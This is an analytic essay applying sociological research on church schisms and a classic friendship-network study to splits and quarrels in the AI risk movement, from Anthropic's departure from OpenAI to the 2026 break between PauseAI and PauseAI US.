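Sutton and Chaves warn against interpreting the curves after they cross, because the two rates do not differ significantly beyond about 15 years. They think the twenty-year span is informative because it is roughly one generation. In their account, adults who remember the old arrangement resist the new one, but if they have not broken away by the time they retire, their successors have grown up with the new arrangement and see nothing to resist. This is plausible, but the study did not include asking churchgoers what they resented.

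### Size, tolerance and the factors that made no difference

In the 1988 study, which Karacuka and Leroch quote at length in *Denominational Schism* (2005), size was the "most powerful single predictor of schism". Larger denominations also split more often in the 2004 figures. Doubling a denomination's membership raises its rate of schism by about 35%, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 2.7. A denomination of a million members is therefore more likely to split than one of 100,000, but ten separate denominations of 100,000 would probably have more splits in total.

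Nobody knows why larger denominations are more likely to split. One speculation in the 1988 study is that growth makes a denomination's boundaries harder to maintain and gives insurgents a chance to seize some of its resources. Sutton and Chaves add that large denominations may contain more kinds of people or may be harder to administer, but say they cannot separate these two explanations with their data. The economists Karacuka and Leroch suggest that members of a large group know less about whom they can trust, so a smaller group becomes more attractive when trust is valuable.

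Denominations in the National Council of Churches or its predecessor, the main liberal federation, split at a rate about 70% lower than other denominations of the same size and history. The 1988 study had found a similar effect, but it counted any denomination that ever joined as a member for its whole existence. Sutton and Chaves used the actual years of membership. They found no significant effect for the two conservative federations, so they attribute the lower rate to liberal tolerance of disagreement rather than to federation itself.

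That would fit Zald and Ash's prediction that organisations demanding agreement on doctrine split more often. But the contrast between the federations is uncertain. The standard error on the conservative estimate is so large that the true effect could be anything from a 70% reduction to a tripling, a range that only just includes the liberal effect. The sample also leaves out most of the denominations in the conservative federations, as Sutton and Chaves acknowledge.

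Many of the factors Sutton and Chaves tested did not predict schism. As they expected, resources did not seem to matter, because a schism redistributes existing congregations and does not need new ones. The Protestant share of the population, the number of Protestant periodicals and the rate of business failures all had no detectable effect. They also expected more schisms after wars, heavy immigration and recent schisms in other denominations, but found none of these effects. Denominations with bishops, which have the most centralized authority, did not split significantly less often than those whose congregations govern themselves.

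Some of these null results are firmer than others. Given the standard error, each extra schism elsewhere in the previous five years is unlikely to have changed a denomination's own schism rate by more than about 16% either way, so any contagion was probably weak. The result for war is compatible with anything from a halving to a near doubling of the rate. The result for central authority comes from a sample without Catholics, Episcopalians or Orthodox Christians, whose churches have the most central authority. Sutton and Chaves expect that including them would show that central authority reduces schism.

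### Do attempts to unify cause splits?

Sutton and Chaves conclude that schisms largely come from resistance to consolidation. They find it ironic that some mergers sought by church leaders to reduce the number of Protestant denominations produced new ones. When the Methodist Episcopal Church, South merged with two other bodies in 1939, some congregations broke away to form the Southern Methodist Church because they refused to share a denomination with Black congregations. The merger explains when they left, but their motive was plainly racism.

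The statistics support the general claim unevenly. They don't include attempts to make congregations obey a national policy, so that part of the argument depends on individual histories such as the Methodist dispute of 1844. They do include measures of central bureaucracy, such as the number of national offices and whether a board coordinated them, but changes in these over the previous five years had no detectable effect on splits. This surprised Sutton and Chaves, who point out that denominations reported such changes irregularly and that the data omit failed attempts to centralise.

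The evidence on mergers is also weaker than the pooled equation suggests. When Sutton and Chaves estimated mergers separately, the split rate one year after a merger was less than a quarter of the rate one year after a founding, and it fell only slowly afterwards. These estimates point away from the theory, but they are so imprecise that the true rate one year after a merger could be anywhere from a fiftieth of the rate after a founding to nearly three times that rate. Sutton and Chaves infer that mergers and foundings have the same effect and combine them, but failing to find a difference with such imprecise estimates is poor evidence that the effects are the same.

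The pattern for foundings is clear, but consolidation may not explain it. New organisations of all kinds are fragile, so newness alone could be the cause. Denominations born in a schism are just as new, yet they fall into the group with the low rate, which is evidence against this explanation. However, that group also includes their parent denominations, so its rate doesn't isolate the new ones. Some denominations may also be quarrelsome from the start. These would split early and leave the "founding or merger" group, and the calmer ones that remained would make the risk appear to fall with time, even if no single denomination became less likely to split.

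The data show that the risk of a split is high in the years after a founding, but the claim that mergers and central control provoke splits still depends mostly on case histories. That claim may well be true, and anyone planning to unite a divided movement should take it seriously as a warning, though the fivefold figure does not measure the effect of a merger.

### Why slavery split some churches and not others

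The churches' disputes over slavery provide closer evidence about enforcement, which the statistics don't measure. Of the eight American denominations with more than 1,000 congregations in 1850, only the Baptists, Methodists and Presbyterians split. *Ministering at the Altar of Slavery* (George 2023) compares two churches that split with two that held together, matched by their formal systems of government. It pairs the Methodists with the Episcopalians, who also had bishops, and the Baptists with the Disciples of Christ, whose congregations also governed themselves.

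Historians have often used theology to explain which churches split over slavery, but it correctly predicts the outcome for only three of the eight denominations. According to this explanation, churches that wanted to reform society should have fought over slavery, and churches that concentrated on saving souls should have avoided the subject. Yet the Baptists and Methodists both concentrated on saving souls, and both split.

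George argues that the outcome depended on whether leaders could silence the abolitionists. Leaders in all four churches tried, because they feared losing the South. The Methodists' General Conference censured two abolitionist clergymen in 1836, and bishops made silence about slavery a condition of keeping church office. But the Conference routinely accepted petitions and by custom sent them to committees that included opposing sides, and the bishops could not control its agenda, so the abolitionists kept raising the issue. Some left in 1841 to form the Wesleyan Methodist Church, in numbers that shocked the leadership and emboldened the abolitionists who stayed. Southerners, who had once asked only for toleration, began to demand moral approval of slavery. By the time the Conference took up the case of the slaveholding bishop in 1844, its leaders expected a schism whatever they decided.

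The Baptists had even less central power. Their General Convention refused to reappoint an abolitionist, Elon Galusha, to its board and replaced him with a slaveholder, but it could not make anyone else keep quiet.

In the Episcopal Church, by contrast, the bishops sat as an upper house that could block any decision of the lower one. In 1834 a mob wrecked the church of Peter Williams, a Black abolitionist priest. In response, his bishop told him to resign from the American Anti-Slavery Society and publish the resignation. The minutes of the church's General Convention record no petition about slavery before the Civil War. Among the Disciples, power was informal. Alexander Campbell, the last surviving founder, edited the leading magazine and ridiculed abolitionists who wrote to it. In 1858 the Disciples' missionary society refused to fund Pardee Butler, an antislavery preacher in Kansas, unless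 he stopped talking about slavery there. Butler and his supporters eventually left, but suppression prevented a national split.

This can be reconciled with Sutton and Chaves's finding that strong central authority held churches together if having authority that members accept is different from trying to assert authority they don't accept. A church's formal rules don't reliably show which of these it has, as the two churches with bishops demonstrate. This may be part of why the statistics on church government showed no relationship with splits.

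George's comparison is limited because it covers only four churches, and the two that split had a larger share of their congregations in slaveholding states (60% and 52%) than the two that did not (40% and 37%). Perhaps a church with a southern majority was bound to react more fiercely. George replies that leaders of the churches that split were more willing to hear abolitionists than leaders of the other two. The Presbyterians are some further evidence against the geographic explanation, since they split with only 38% of their congregations in slaveholding states. George left them out because historians dispute the causes of their first schism, in 1837.

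The argument also risks being circular, because leaders who win always look powerful afterwards. George partly avoids this by pointing to rules about petitions and agendas that anyone could have read before the outcome. The Episcopalians and Disciples stayed united by continuing to tolerate slavery, so the absence of a split shouldn't be taken as a sign that a group is in good order.

### When congregations could leave with their buildings

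Leaving is harder for a congregation that would lose its building. Sutton and Chaves expected this to hold some denominations together, but their measures of central control showed no such effect. A more direct test came later, when the United Methodist Church adopted a temporary exit rule after a special session of its General Conference in 2019, during conflict over its policies on LGBTQ people. According to the Duke Religion and Social Change Lab, a congregation could leave and keep its property if it completed the process by 31 December 2023 and paid its share of the church's outstanding pension liabilities.

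For several years, few congregations left under the rule. According to UM News' *Study shows shift in disaffiliations* (2023), about 2,000 of some 30,500 US congregations had done so by the end of 2022. In January 2023, Christianity Today's *United Methodists Lose 1,800 Churches in Split Over LGBT Stance* (2023) described the losses as less dramatic than some had feared. PBS's *A quarter of United Methodist churches in U.S. have left during split* (2023) counts 5,641 congregations that received permission to leave in 2023 alone, as the deadline approached. The yearly departure rate rose from under 2% of congregations to about 20%.

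In all, 7,631 congregations left the United Methodist Church, or 25% of its congregations and 24% of its US members, according to the Lewis Center for Church Leadership's *Twenty-Five Percent of Churches Disaffiliated from the United Methodist Church*. By December, Christianity Today (2023) was calling the split the largest schism in an American denomination since the Civil War.

The offer's approaching deadline is a more likely explanation for the surge in 2023 than a tenfold increase in disagreement about sexuality, because it forced congregations that might have argued for another decade to decide. Some may also have followed their neighbours. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Northwest Texas Conference lost 162 of its 200 congregations, and about 70% of departing churches were in the Southeast and South Central regions. Sutton and Chaves found no sign that schisms spread between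 denominations, but they could not see whether departures spread between congregations in the same county.

This test is imperfect because the church offered an exit in response to a serious conflict, so the 25% reflects both how many congregations wanted to leave and how easy leaving had become. A better test would compare the Methodists with a denomination that had a similar conflict but tried to keep the buildings, such as the Episcopal Church, which went to court over the property of departing congregations. Three-quarters of the Methodist congregations stayed even though they could have paid to leave with their buildings, presumably because some agreed with the denomination and others could not afford the payment or were divided.

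Closing the window made it harder to leave but did not stop departures. In October 2026 the leaders of Highland Park, a very large Dallas congregation in a legal dispute with its regional conference, proposed leaving. UM News' *Highland Park proposes leaving denomination* (2026) said that a congregational vote would not be enough to leave. The congregation voted to leave later that month, and WORLD's *United Methodist megachurch cuts ties with denomination* (2026) described the break as complete.

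The departures also raise doubt about Sutton and Chaves's explanation of why a schism should protect against another one, which is that it separates the quarrelling factions and leaves each side more uniform. In North Carolina, the Duke Religion and Social Change Lab found that the clergy who left were much more conservative than those who stayed, but that the remaining churches had become more politically diverse. This is one state, and political diversity is not the same as disagreement about doctrine. Still, if the result is typical, the quiet period after a schism may come more from exhaustion, or from leaders having learned to avoid provocation, than from agreement.

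### Who goes with whom

In the early 1970s the anthropologist Wayne Zachary spent two years observing a karate club at an American university. Its instructor and its administrator fell out over the price of lessons, and the instructor eventually left to start a new club, taking about half the members. In a 1977 paper, Zachary asked whether a map of the friendships among the 34 members could have predicted who would leave.

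Zachary gave each friendship a strength, based on the number of settings in which the two people met outside lessons and club meetings. The method treats friendships as pipes, with stronger ones being wider, and calculates how much could flow from the instructor to the administrator. The flow is limited by the minimum cut, which is the set of friendships with the smallest total strength whose removal would leave no path between the two leaders. The people on each side of this cut are the predicted factions.

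For example, in an invented club of six people, the instructor has friendships of strength 3 with Ben and Cara, who are friends with each other at strength 2. The administrator has friendships of strength 3 with Dan and Eve, who are also friends at strength 2. Two friendships of strength 1 connect the groups, one between Cara and Dan and the other between Ben and Eve. Separating the groups breaks only those two friendships, which have a total strength of 2. Separating the instructor from everyone else would break friendships with a total strength of 6. Moving Cara to the administrator's side would also break a total of 6, because she would lose her ties to the instructor and Ben, and Ben would lose his tie to Eve. No other division breaks less than 6. The method therefore predicts that Ben and Cara will follow the instructor and that Dan and Eve will stay with the administrator.

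In the real club, the minimum cut put 33 of the 34 people on the side they joined. The exception had closer friends in the administrator's faction but followed the instructor. He was three weeks from his black belt test and would have had to start again in another style if he had stayed with the administrator.

*Inference for graphs and networks* (2009) lists 78 friendships, only 10 of them between members of the two eventual groups of 16 and 18. About 25% of the possible pairs within the same group were friends, compared with 3.5% of the pairs across groups. The groups can also be recovered from the friendships without Zachary's method. *Community structure in social and biological networks* used a different procedure that ignored the strength of the friendships, and it also misplaced only one person.

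One club of 34 people is a small basis for a general rule, and it was a favourable case. Zachary's method started with the names of the two leaders and assumed there would be two sides. Some methods do worse without that information. *Community Structure in Graphs* (2007) notes that the best division of the karate club is into four groups, according to a popular measure of how well a network divides into clusters. Zachary also recorded the friendships over the same two years in which the quarrel developed, so some members may have dropped friends on the other side before the club broke up, in which case the map partly shows a split already under way.

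Experiments give the idea some independent support. Hart and Van Vugt ran one study with an imagined scenario and two with small groups in a laboratory, and found that after a conflict, groups tended to split along existing subgroup lines. On this account, subgroups are only potential lines of division until a conflict arises.

A friendship map can predict which side people will take in a split, but not whether or when the split will happen. Every connected network has a minimum cut, even that of a club whose members get along and will never divide. Zachary's calculation would have produced two factions in the karate club even if nobody had ever argued about the price of lessons.

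## The splits since 2021, case by case

The evidence on the AI risk movement's splits comes from interviews, court testimony, announcements and arguments on internet forums, mostly from people who had already taken a side. Nobody inside OpenAI in 2020 or PauseAI in 2024 kept notes comparable to those of the anthropologist who watched the karate club break up.

By the definition used here, there have been two clear splits and two doubtful ones since 2021. Several other events looked like splits in the news but were expulsions, planned offshoots, changes of allegiance, or quarrels in which nobody left.

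### Anthropic leaves OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but in 2019 it added a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, led much of the work on its early language models. In December 2020 OpenAI announced that he was leaving with a handful of colleagues to start a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. The announcement was friendly, and OpenAI said it supported the move. The group founded Anthropic the next year.

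Amodei's own account is less friendly, and it isn't the one most people repeat. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that the group had left over the Microsoft deal or over selling products as such, and noted that he had helped commercialise GPT-3. He was concerned with how the company's leaders went about these things and whether he could trust their reasons. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and show that another way works. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, Keach Hagey also describes a struggle over control of the language-model research, with Amodei and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman on opposite sides.

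These accounts are compatible. The quarrel was about method and who should decide, and hardly about aims, since both companies said they wanted to build very capable AI and make it safe. There is no sign that OpenAI tried to impose a new common policy on the group just before the group left. The closest things to such a policy were the profit-making arm and the Microsoft investment, but Amodei stayed for more than a year after both.

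Funding made the departure possible. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had funded AI safety work for years. Moskovitz also invested, so the movement's own donors helped pay for its first split. Anthropic raised another $580 million in 2022 in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire and a prominent effective altruist.

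Anthropic was at first more cautious than OpenAI. It had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI started that race in November by releasing ChatGPT. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and received billions in investment from Amazon and Google. In February 2026 it dropped its safety pledge. On 19 November 2026 it listed its shares in a record offering, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and the first day's closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

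Niebuhr thought a sect needed a generation or two to become respectable, but Anthropic went from breakaway to the largest stock market listing on record in under six years. Its founders could fairly answer that they never meant to be poor or obscure, and that the company grew as planned, since their argument for working on frontier models always required them to stay near the front. But the pledge Anthropic dropped was also part of the plan, and the listing adds many shareholders who never agreed to any plan about safety.

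### The OpenAI board crisis of 2023

The quarrel at OpenAI in November 2023 did not end in a split. On 17 November the company's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft offered both men jobs running a new AI unit, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him had left the board.

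The two sides still disagree about the cause. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in a May 2024 podcast that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. OpenAI hired a law firm to review the events and published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four, later testified that he had sent the independent directors a long memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other.

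Several of the directors worried about safety, but their charge against the chief executive was about honesty, so these events don't fit the popular story of a fight between caution and speed very well. The board had the formal power to dismiss him, but the dispute tested whether it could do so when the staff supported him. George's comparison of the churches that divided over slavery also focused on the difference between the power that rules give to leaders and the power that members will accept.

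At OpenAI, an easy exit probably prevented a split, although easy exits are usually assumed to cause them, as the Methodist departures of 2023 seem to show. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable, so they got what they wanted and nobody left. In Hirschman's terms, a credible exit strengthened their voice. They also had a reason to keep the company intact, because a sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion was pending. The directors' supporters had no comparable offer and were too few to make a threat.

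A walkout to Microsoft would also have been an unusual schism. Most of the signatories were engineers who liked their chief executive and valued their shares, and joining one of the world's largest software companies would have lowered their tension with society. In the same week, according to Reuters, the board asked Amodei whether he would replace Altman and merge Anthropic with OpenAI. He declined. Sutton and Chaves's work suggests this was fortunate, since the merger would have forced two groups that had separated three years earlier back together during a mutiny.

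### Safe Superintelligence and the departures of 2024

The losing side left slowly, mostly one person at a time. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received it. Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work among other teams.

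Leike wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", while Sutskever said he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AI. Altman replied to Leike, agreeing that the company had more to do.

Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that OpenAI's exit papers threatened former employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. No church in the statistical record could take back what a departing minister had already earned, and the closest equivalent is taking the church building.

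In June 2024 Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with the investor Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. The company said it would make a single product, a safe superintelligence, and would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. By September it had about ten employees and had raised $1 billion, and in 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion. Gross left for Meta that summer. In November 2025, when the company still had no customers, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it might change its plan to release nothing until it had built superintelligence, partly because there was value in letting the world see powerful AI.

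Whether this was a split is debatable. The company claims the same cause as OpenAI, and its founders presented it as a purer version. But only two of the three came from OpenAI, and most of the safety researchers who left that year went elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August. The split that created Anthropic may have made another one less necessary. A discontented researcher who wanted to work on frontier models at a more cautious company had to found one in 2020, but could apply for a job at Anthropic by 2024. Sutton and Chaves suggest that a schism reduces conflict in the parent organization by removing one faction, but OpenAI's case points to a different mechanism, in which discontented people keep leaving for the breakaway group a few at a time.

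### Mechanize, and leaving for the other side

Epoch AI, a research group founded in 2022, tracks trends in AI such as the computing power used to train models. Open Philanthropy provided much of its funding, and people in the safety-focused camp relied on its figures. In April 2025 Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu announced a company called Mechanize with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had also worked at Epoch. Mechanize would build simulated workplaces and training data to teach AI to do every kind of job, with the stated goal of fully automating the economy.

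Many in the movement took this as a betrayal. They argued that donors had paid Epoch to help society prepare for AI and that its staff were now using the resulting expertise to speed AI up. Epoch's reputation was already damaged because, a few months earlier, it had been late to disclose that OpenAI had funded one of its mathematics benchmarks. Mechanize's founders replied that automating labour would make almost everyone far richer. In a later essay they argued that full automation is inevitable and that people can only choose whether to hasten it.

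No one is known to have tried to discipline Epoch's staff before the announcement. The founders seem to have differed from their critics about aims, and investors were willing to fund the founders. Those investors included Patel and Gross. Gross was a co-founder of a company devoted to safe superintelligence and was now also backing one devoted to automating all work.

Mechanize does not meet the definition of a split, because its founders left the cause to start a business and the company does not claim to serve that cause. The case still matters for the theories because it is the only departure that clearly went towards acceleration. It also shows how easily skills move between camps, since measuring how fast AI improves and helping it improve faster require many of the same people.

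### PauseAI expels the founders of Stop AI

The campaigning groups have far less money than the labs and have had clearer splits. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that the name came from the Future of Life Institute's open letter and that only a handful of people came to the first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The group registered as a Dutch foundation in February 2024 (PauseAI, *Legal Information*). In the autumn of 2025, when it announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute and advertised four paid posts, PauseAI had over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries.

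Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had worked on wild animal welfare, founded PauseAI US, the American counterpart to PauseAI. She did so because, as she said in the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, she saw an approach after the pause letter "that wasn't being tried". The two organizations shared a name and a demand but had separate leaders.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI. Reichstadter had a long record of civil disobedience for other causes. In 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, and he had gone on hunger strike over climate change. According to Morgan (2026), who interviewed him for UnHerd, the two men bonded over the idea of direct action against AI companies, which PauseAI does not allow. Kirchner was already organising under the slogan "No AGI", and PauseAI US had held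 a protest with him outside OpenAI's offices in February 2024.

Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* quotes a similar statement from PauseAI that Stop AI formed because PauseAI's leaders would not permit illegal protests. People in Stop AI say they chose to leave because they thought lawful protest was too polite for an emergency and wanted to use the methods of earlier campaigns, such as sit-ins and deliberately seeking arrest. The two sides agree that they split over illegal protest and differ mainly on who ended the relationship.

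Stop AI, founded in 2024, demands a permanent ban on AI at least as capable as humans. Its members blocked OpenAI's doors, and in February 2025 police arrested three of them. That November, an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage during an event in San Francisco to serve Altman with a subpoena for their trial. The founders needed hardly any money for the blockades, but they did need free time, a few friends and a willingness to go to jail.

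Stop AI was also hostile to the people and groups closest to it. Transformer describes a member taking the stage at an effective altruism conference to insult a trustee of Anthropic and then the audience, and the group has criticised Yudkowsky, who wants much the same thing it does. Emile Torres, a well-known critic of effective altruism and the AI safety movement, was one of its prominent supporters. Stop AI was in much more tension with the AI companies than PauseAI was, and in almost as much tension with the rest of the AI risk movement as with the companies.

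This split is the closest case in the record to the enforcement that Sutton and Chaves had in mind, because a leadership applied a common rule and the people who would not accept it set up on their own. But church-sect theory assumes that strict rules usually set members apart from society, whereas PauseAI's strictest rules keep its members acceptable to society. PauseAI counts property damage as violence, and PauseAI US inspects placards before a protest and assigns a volunteer to keep the pavement clear. These rules screen out the most zealous people and keep the moderate ones, while the food rules and dress codes that Iannaccone described do the opposite.

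### Stop AI loses both its founders

Stop AI then had its own quarrel. Reichstadter was the first founder to go, in August 2025. Morgan says he left amid internal disputes, but Stop AI said in a statement quoted by Goldman that it removed both founders that year. Neither account explains the disputes, so it's hard to tell whether he left by choice.

In late October the members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who wanted a less frightening message. The group had marched behind a banner saying "AI Will Kill Us All", and Hall thought people who are too scared tend to shut down. Kirchner objected to the change. In November he walked out of a planning meeting after an argument over the wording for a demonstration. Hall says Kirchner came back that evening, asked for the group's money, and hit him several times in the head when he refused. Hall also says Kirchner apologised the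 next day but said he no longer believed in nonviolence. Stop AI expelled Kirchner and warned the police and the AI companies. Kirchner then disappeared, and his version is not on record.

New leaders softened the message and a founder felt betrayed, which fits Stark and Bainbridge's account of how splits begin. But they would expect the strict members to leave together, and Kirchner left alone. Reichstadter kept protesting and told Morgan he was looking for "a viable coalition of individuals", but by early 2026 he had not founded a rival organisation. The case is therefore a removal of leaders, not a split, although in a group this small the difference may depend on whether either man had a couple of friends willing to leave with him.

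Stop AI survived. By April 2026 it had five co-leaders, and members of Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group, were advising it on how to look after its people. It also spoke more about jobs, surveillance and weapons. This was the kind of softening Niebuhr described, but it happened because the group wanted more supporters and because of the crisis in November, not because of wealth or respectability.

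### PauseAI and PauseAI US part company

The remaining pause advocates looked like a single organisation to outsiders for two years after they expelled Stop AI's founders. In early 2026, PauseAI's website still listed Elmore among the leaders of its national chapters. Later that year, apparently in early September, PauseAI's international body told its volunteers that it "officially disendorses" the current leadership of PauseAI US.

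The stated reason was Elmore's public attacks on people who work at AI companies or mix with those who do. In the email, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, wrote that PauseAI condemns harmful actions but does not attack anyone's character, because doing so conflicts with its commitment to nonviolence and does not work. In the spring, after an attack on Altman's home, PauseAI had similarly called personal attacks unethical, whether or not they served the cause, in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*.

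Elmore and her supporters think the opposite is true. They argue that polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency, that a confrontation can be the first step towards someone changing their mind, and that public rebukes bring in recruits and donations. Elmore thinks it is wrong to work for the AI companies or defend them, and that there is no "right" way to say so. Alvaro Cuba, who raises money for PauseAI US, made a milder case in a comment on a PauseAI fundraising appeal. He wrote that people who join AI companies receive almost nothing but praise on social media, so some scepticism has value.

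On the other side, Dave Kasten, who works on AI safety, wrote in the same comments that Elmore had repeatedly likened him to a supporter of slavery after he went to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended. He had asked both organisations to stop the comparisons and said both had refused. Others objected to her call for a "Nuremberg trial" of AI company employees, although at least one commenter defended criminal trials as the peaceful way to deal with people who endanger others.

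Many readers accepted the separation but not the reasoning. Yudkowsky wrote that in PauseAI's position he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably change the name, but he did not endorse each of its arguments. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it absurd to treat criticism of character as a kind of violence, since people need to judge each other's character to cooperate. His objection seems right. PauseAI had a reasonable complaint about how one leader treated people, but it turned the complaint into a principle so broad that it forbids even accurately calling someone a liar. One charitable commenter suggested that describing the leader's behaviour in detail would have looked petty.

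The timing suggests two further causes, the first of which is consolidation. From December 2025 PauseAI replaced a loose leadership of about twenty people with a paid executive team. It wrote a charter that every chapter must follow, a code of conduct that every member signs, and a licence for the name that it can withdraw. PauseAI US used the name but answered to nobody and had its own tone, which was already awkward and became much more so under the new arrangement. This is roughly what Sutton and Chaves would expect, but the link is a guess, because there is no public evidence that PauseAI asked PauseAI US to sign anything.

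The other is money. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, and in a summer 2026 appeal it said that its funds would run out in October. One commenter claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large donor to AI safety work, had refused to support PauseAI because the fund would not finance advocacy or anything resembling a call for violence. Another said that big funders disliked PauseAI US and avoided PauseAI by association. If so, severing the tie was partly a message to donors. The claims are second-hand, but the incentive plainly existed. In a survey of grassroots groups, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argues that a chronic shortage of money makes them timid.

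Money also helps explain why the break was possible. PauseAI US had its own legal status, its own donors and three employees, so the international body could disown its leaders but not dismiss them. PauseAI UK would have found it harder to survive a quarrel because, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, it depended on the international body's funds until mid-2026 and had no funding arranged after that.

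I count this as a doubtful split.

The two organizations had shared a name, a demand and a list of chapters, but each now claims to represent the cause without the other. They were already legally separate, and nobody walked out of either.

### Offshoots, dismissals and quarrels that ended quietly

New organisations often come from old ones without a quarrel. ControlAI began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI start-up run by Connor Leahy, and was not founded by a breakaway faction. It lobbies politicians and buys advertising but holds no demonstrations. It once hired a blimp to fly over an international summit on AI safety. Transformer notes that ControlAI is very critical of Open Philanthropy, but it was never part of that organisation. It is also on good terms with other groups in the movement, and in 2025 it planned a book launch with PauseAI UK.

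The Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman in 2025 to run its public engagement. It parted ways with him soon afterwards, when it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the proper response to the danger. Sherman started his own group, but nobody left with him, so this was a dismissal rather than a split.

Quarrels that could have caused a split and didn't are harder to find, because nobody announces them. Anthropic's decision to drop its safety pledge in February 2026 is a good candidate. If a belief in betrayal were enough to cause a split, the decision should have led to one, since the company was full of people who had joined because of such promises, and investors would have funded a breakaway by almost any of them. Some individuals resigned that year, but no faction is known to have left. Humans in Control, a campaign founded in January 2026, is a weaker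 comparison. It announced that its founder, Vael Gates, had handed over to Jon Warnow in August. There is no sign of a dispute, so the case shows only that a young campaign can change its leader peacefully.

### The cases compared

The table lists the four splits first. "Common rule" means an attempt, shortly before the break, to impose a policy or an authority on people who had been deciding for themselves. Tension is measured relative to the body the group left. Several entries are judgement calls.

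| Case | Trigger | Quarrel over | Common rule first? | What made leaving possible | Tension of the new group | Coded as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021 | Distrust of OpenAI's leaders | Tactics, authority | None known | $124 million, partly from safety donors | Higher at first, much lower later | Split |
| Stop AI, 2024 | PauseAI's ban on illegal protest | Tactics | Yes | Very little needed | Higher | Split |
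| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Defeat in the board crisis, neglect of the safety team | Tactics, authority | Unclear | $1 billion within months | Slightly higher | Doubtful split |
| PauseAI and PauseAI US, 2026 | Elmore's attacks on individuals | Tactics, authority | Probably | Separate staff and donors | Higher for PauseAI US | Doubtful split |
| Mechanize, 2025 | A plan to automate all work | Aims | None known | Private investors | Lower | Change of camp |
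| Stop AI's founders, 2025 | New message, alleged assault | Tactics, authority | Partly | Nothing | No new group | Removal |
| ControlAI, 2023 | Planned launch | No known quarrel | No | Conjecture's support | Higher | Offshoot |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Dismissal of Altman | Authority | Yes | Jobs at Microsoft | Would have been lower | Averted |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Dropped safety pledge | Aims, tactics | No, a rule lapsed | Plentiful investment | No new group | No split |
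| Humans in Control, 2026 | Founder's handover | No known quarrel | No | Unknown | No new group | Succession |

In each of the four splits, both sides wanted roughly the same future and disagreed mainly about how to get there or who should decide. This follows partly from the definition of a split, which excludes people who change their aims, as the founders of Mechanize did, because they no longer claim the same cause.

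### How the predictions fare

The prediction about direction fits these cases best. Breakaways from groups that were growing more respectable should be more radical, and all four were, at least at the start. OpenAI was becoming a business when Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence left it, and PauseAI was turning professional when it disowned Elmore. Stop AI fits less exactly, because PauseAI in 2024 was enforcing a moderate rule it already had. Mechanize moved in the opposite direction, although Epoch had not been growing more militant, so the Mechanize split counts against the theory if one includes it.

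The timing fits the theory less well. A common rule clearly came before one split and probably before another, but there is no sign of one before the founding of Anthropic. The averted split at OpenAI involved one of the strongest assertions of authority in the table. So attempts at control were about as common in quarrels that did not end in a split as in those that did. They may still matter for volunteer campaigns, where both positive cases occurred. But expulsions will always seem to support the theory, because a rule must exist before a member can be expelled for breaking it.

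The prediction about betrayal and lost influence fits Sutskever, who tried to change OpenAI as a board member, failed, lost his seat and left six months later. It fits Amodei less well. As head of research he had more influence than nearly anyone else in the company, and he seems to have left because he did not have the last word. Perhaps ambitious people feel they have no voice unless they make the final decision, but a theory that allows this can explain any departure. The quiet at Anthropic in 2026 also needs explaining. Its staff may have thought that they still had a say, that the pledge was unwise, or that their shares were about to become very valuable.

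Niebuhr's cycle is half right. Anthropic softened as it gained money and access, but its disappointed members did not found the most radical group. Reichstadter came from climate and abortion protests. Elmore fits the prediction better, since she had been active in effective altruism and has become increasingly critical of it, but she started a new group without leading anyone out of an older one.

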